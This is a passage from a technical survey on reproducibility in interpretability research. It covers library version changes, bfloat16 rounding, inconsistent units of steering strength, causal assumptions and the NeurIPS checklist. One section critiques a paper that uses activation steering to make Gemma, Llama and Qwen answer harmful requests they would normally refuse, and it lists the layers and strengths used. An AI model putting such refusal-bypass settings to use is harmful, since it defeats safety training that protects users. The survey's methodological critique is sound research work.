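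The old interface also changed the weights when it loaded a model. By default, it merged the learned normalization scales into the next matrix and centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the coordinates of each vector they add average zero. GPT-2 gives the same predictions either way because its LayerNorm subtracts the average, but the activations differ. For example, centring turns the vector (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0) and reduces its length from 3.74 to 1.41. A steering vector of length 1 then has a relative strength of 0.71 instead of 0.27, even if its effect on the model is identical.

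In April 2026, TransformerLens introduced the TransformerBridge interface, which keeps Hugging Face's own code and adds a common set of site names (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The bridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing, so a researcher who moves an old GPT-2 experiment to it without that setting may measure different residual norms. It supported 48 architectures at launch, though support for hybrid and recurrent models was only a rough proof of concept. TransformerLens now lists more than 50 architecture families. The old interface still works throughout version 3, but Larson, the library's main maintainer, plans to remove it in the next major version.

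NNsight, another library, has always run the original model code. This reproduces the model exactly, but researchers have to deal with changes to Transformers and with component names that differ between model families. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that from Transformers 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers returned a single array of activations instead of a tuple whose first item was that array. This change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

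Suppose a researcher steers eight prompts at once with code that changes the first item of whatever the layer returns. In the older versions, that item holds the activations for all eight prompts, but in the newer ones it holds only those for the first prompt. The code then steers only one of the eight prompts, so the average effect looks much weaker.

nnterp, which Dumas built on top of NNsight, gives the modules common names and tests each model when it loads. The tests check the shapes of the activations, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether interventions affect the output, and whether skipping layers works as expected. They caught the Transformers 4.54 change on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, and subtle errors can still get through.

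The newest of these tools is interp-engine, from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that it defines 34 standard sites across architectures, including sites in models with several residual streams. On large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes more than 40 times as much text per second as the Transformers library. Lin's team compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found multiple errors in the others. The announcement doesn't give the size of these errors, so it is unclear whether they would have changed any published result.

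Studies need to report a library's version as well as its name, because versions can differ in how they handle a model. Version 5 of Transformers changed how the library loads weights and tokenizes text, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. The library had reached version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026 (Releasebot, *Hugging Face Release Notes*, 2026).

### Numerical differences and precision

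Even correct implementations don't give exactly the same numbers, because computers round at each step. TransformerLens' debugging guide gives these typical limits for the largest difference between the bridge and the original model:

| Precision | Attention code | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Plain | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit | Optimized for speed | Below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | Plain | Below 0.01 |

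TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers to distinguish rounding from a bug. Differences caused by rounding shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while those caused by a bug stay about the same size.

Small rounding errors can grow in a mixture-of-experts model because they can change which expert the router selects when two have almost equal scores. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the old interface's errors in the logits of Mixtral, one such model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision.

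Rounding can also remove part of a weak steering vector. Numbers in bfloat16 have eight significant binary digits, so the available values near 3 are about 0.016 apart. A vector of length 0.4 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds about 0.006 to each. This is less than half that gap, so a coordinate near 3 rounds back to its old value. Near 17,664, the largest coordinate recorded in Qwen3-8B, the available values are 128 apart.

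### Units of steering strength

Steering studies also measure strength in different units. The table gives the length of the vector that each study adds at a strength of 1:

| Study | Length of the added vector at strength 1 |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The residual norm |
| Xenos and colleagues | The residual norm of the individual token |
| Presa and Oliveira | 1 |
| *Kernelized Activation Steering*, refusal experiments | 1 |
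| *Kernelized Activation Steering*, main multiple-choice experiments | The length of the mean difference |
| Yap, autonomy vector | 10.6 |
| Srivastav | The average distance between two languages along the chosen direction |
| Ali and colleagues | The average length of the differences behind the vector |

A strength of 1 means the same thing in only two of these rows. To convert between the others, a reader needs the vector's length and the residual norm at the steered layer.

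### A steering paper in detail

*Kernelized Activation Steering* reports more about its settings than its main text alone suggests, because much of the information is in an appendix. Its method replaces the fixed steering vector with a direction that depends on the current activation. One set of experiments makes three tuned models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse:

| Detail | What the paper gives | What remains unclear |
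|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Revision of the files |
| Layer | 22, 12 and 18, respectively | Whether the count starts at 0 or 1 |
| Site | Residual stream | Input or output of the layer |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Whether later tokens are also steered |
| Strength | 200, 5 and 10, as absolute lengths | Residual norms at these layers |
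| Precision | None in the description of the experiments | 16-bit, 32-bit or another format |
| Chat template | None in the description of the experiments | Exact input tokens |
| Reason for the models | None in the description of the experiments | Why these three |

The paper's appendix states that the new method and a rival method, Curveball, use the same layer in each model. However, the tables of settings list layer 22 in Gemma and layer 12 in Llama for the new method, and layers 23 and 13 for Curveball. The mismatch could be a difference in counting, since the paper's mathematical notation counts layers from 1 and code usually counts from 0. But the search allowed both layers in each pair, so the methods probably did use different layers.

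The paper is also inconsistent about the token position. The appendix gives the last prompt token as the default, while the conclusion describes the method as updating every token. The choice could change the result considerably.

The steering strengths are 200 in Gemma and 5 in Llama. Dividing them by the mean residual norms that Bhandari and Wade measured in the same two models, 403.3 and 9.4, gives relative strengths of about 0.50 and 0.53. The norms may come from different layers and do come from different prompts, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it still suggests that most of the fortyfold difference in strength comes from the models' norms.

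In a separate comparison on Gemma, the paper lists a strength of 2.5 for the ordinary mean difference and 300 for the new method, both at layer 23. The two methods reached almost the same result, 39.5% and 40.2%. The 2.5 appears to multiply the mean-difference vector, while the 300 is an absolute length, so the new method didn't necessarily push the model 120 times as hard.

The researchers released their code, and readers may be able to use it to answer most of these questions. But they need the right library versions to run it, and they shouldn't have to run it just to compare the paper with another one.

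### Assumptions behind causal claims

Other researchers can repeat an experiment if a paper reports its complete settings, but the conclusion may still depend on unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the internal mechanisms of neural networks for what they call identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim.

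A researcher who removes a property and sees no change in behaviour must assume that the removal was complete to conclude that the model doesn't use the property. Removal was usually incomplete in Jiang's experiments.

None of the ten papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none fully tested whether its causal claim could fail. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of an effect, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Only two clearly separated the measure from the claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

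Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, because a paper can explain its assumptions well while describing its methods. The sample included two probing papers but none mainly about steering vectors.

Lin and Liu then had two human coders classify 30 papers, and again found no dedicated sections. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show what sections the full paper has. The coders agreed in only 57% of cases on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

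Lin and Liu's proposal for authors doesn't depend on these counts. They want papers to state whether they make a causal claim, list its assumptions, test at least one or explain what would count against it, and describe how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that authors could respond with standard phrases. In probing studies, a test such as fitting a new probe after a removal would be harder to replace with a standard phrase.

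### What the NeurIPS checklist would catch

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist on reproducibility and research ethics. The 2026 guidelines from NeurIPS would catch some of the omissions described here:

| Missing detail | Does the checklist ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint revision | Yes, as the version of each existing asset |
| Software versions | Yes, as part of the environment, if the authors provide code |
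| Value of the layer and strength | Yes, as hyperparameters |
| Layer numbering, site and unit of strength | Not specifically |
| Precision, chat template and first token | Not specifically |
| Assumptions behind a causal claim | Only as part of a general question about limitations |

The general questions could cover every row because they concern all the information needed to reproduce the main results, but authors have to recognize which details matter. *Kernelized Activation Steering* answers "yes" to the questions on reproducibility, code and experimental settings, despite the ambiguities in its text. Under the guidelines, answering "no" is also generally not grounds for rejection, and authors can usually leave out their code.

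A short supplement for papers that read or change activations would be more practical than adding every interpretability setting to a general machine learning checklist, which would become too long. Reviewers could check the supplement in a few minutes.

### Details worth reporting

- The exact checkpoint, with its revision and whether it is a base or tuned model. Instruction tuning lowered the largest activation in Qwen2.5-32B.
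- One complete example of the input tokens, including the template and any beginning-of-text marker. In Gemma-2-2B, switching that marker off removed most of the first principal component's share of the variance.
- The site, with the layer count's starting point and whether the vector enters or leaves the layer. In Qwen3-8B, massive activations appear within the seventh layer, so its input and output are very different.
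- The token positions. In Bhandari and Wade's experiment, steering every position lowered accuracy on MMLU, but steering only the last one did not.
- The length of the added vector and the median residual norm over ordinary tokens. The coefficients that worked in Llama and Gemma differed far more than the relative strengths did.
- How the researchers chose the layer and strength, and on which data. Function vectors succeeded much more often with the best settings than with the default ones.
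- The precision of the weights and activations. Compressing Mistral's weights to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy even without steering.
- The versions of all libraries that load or change the model. The change in Transformers 4.54 is one example of why.
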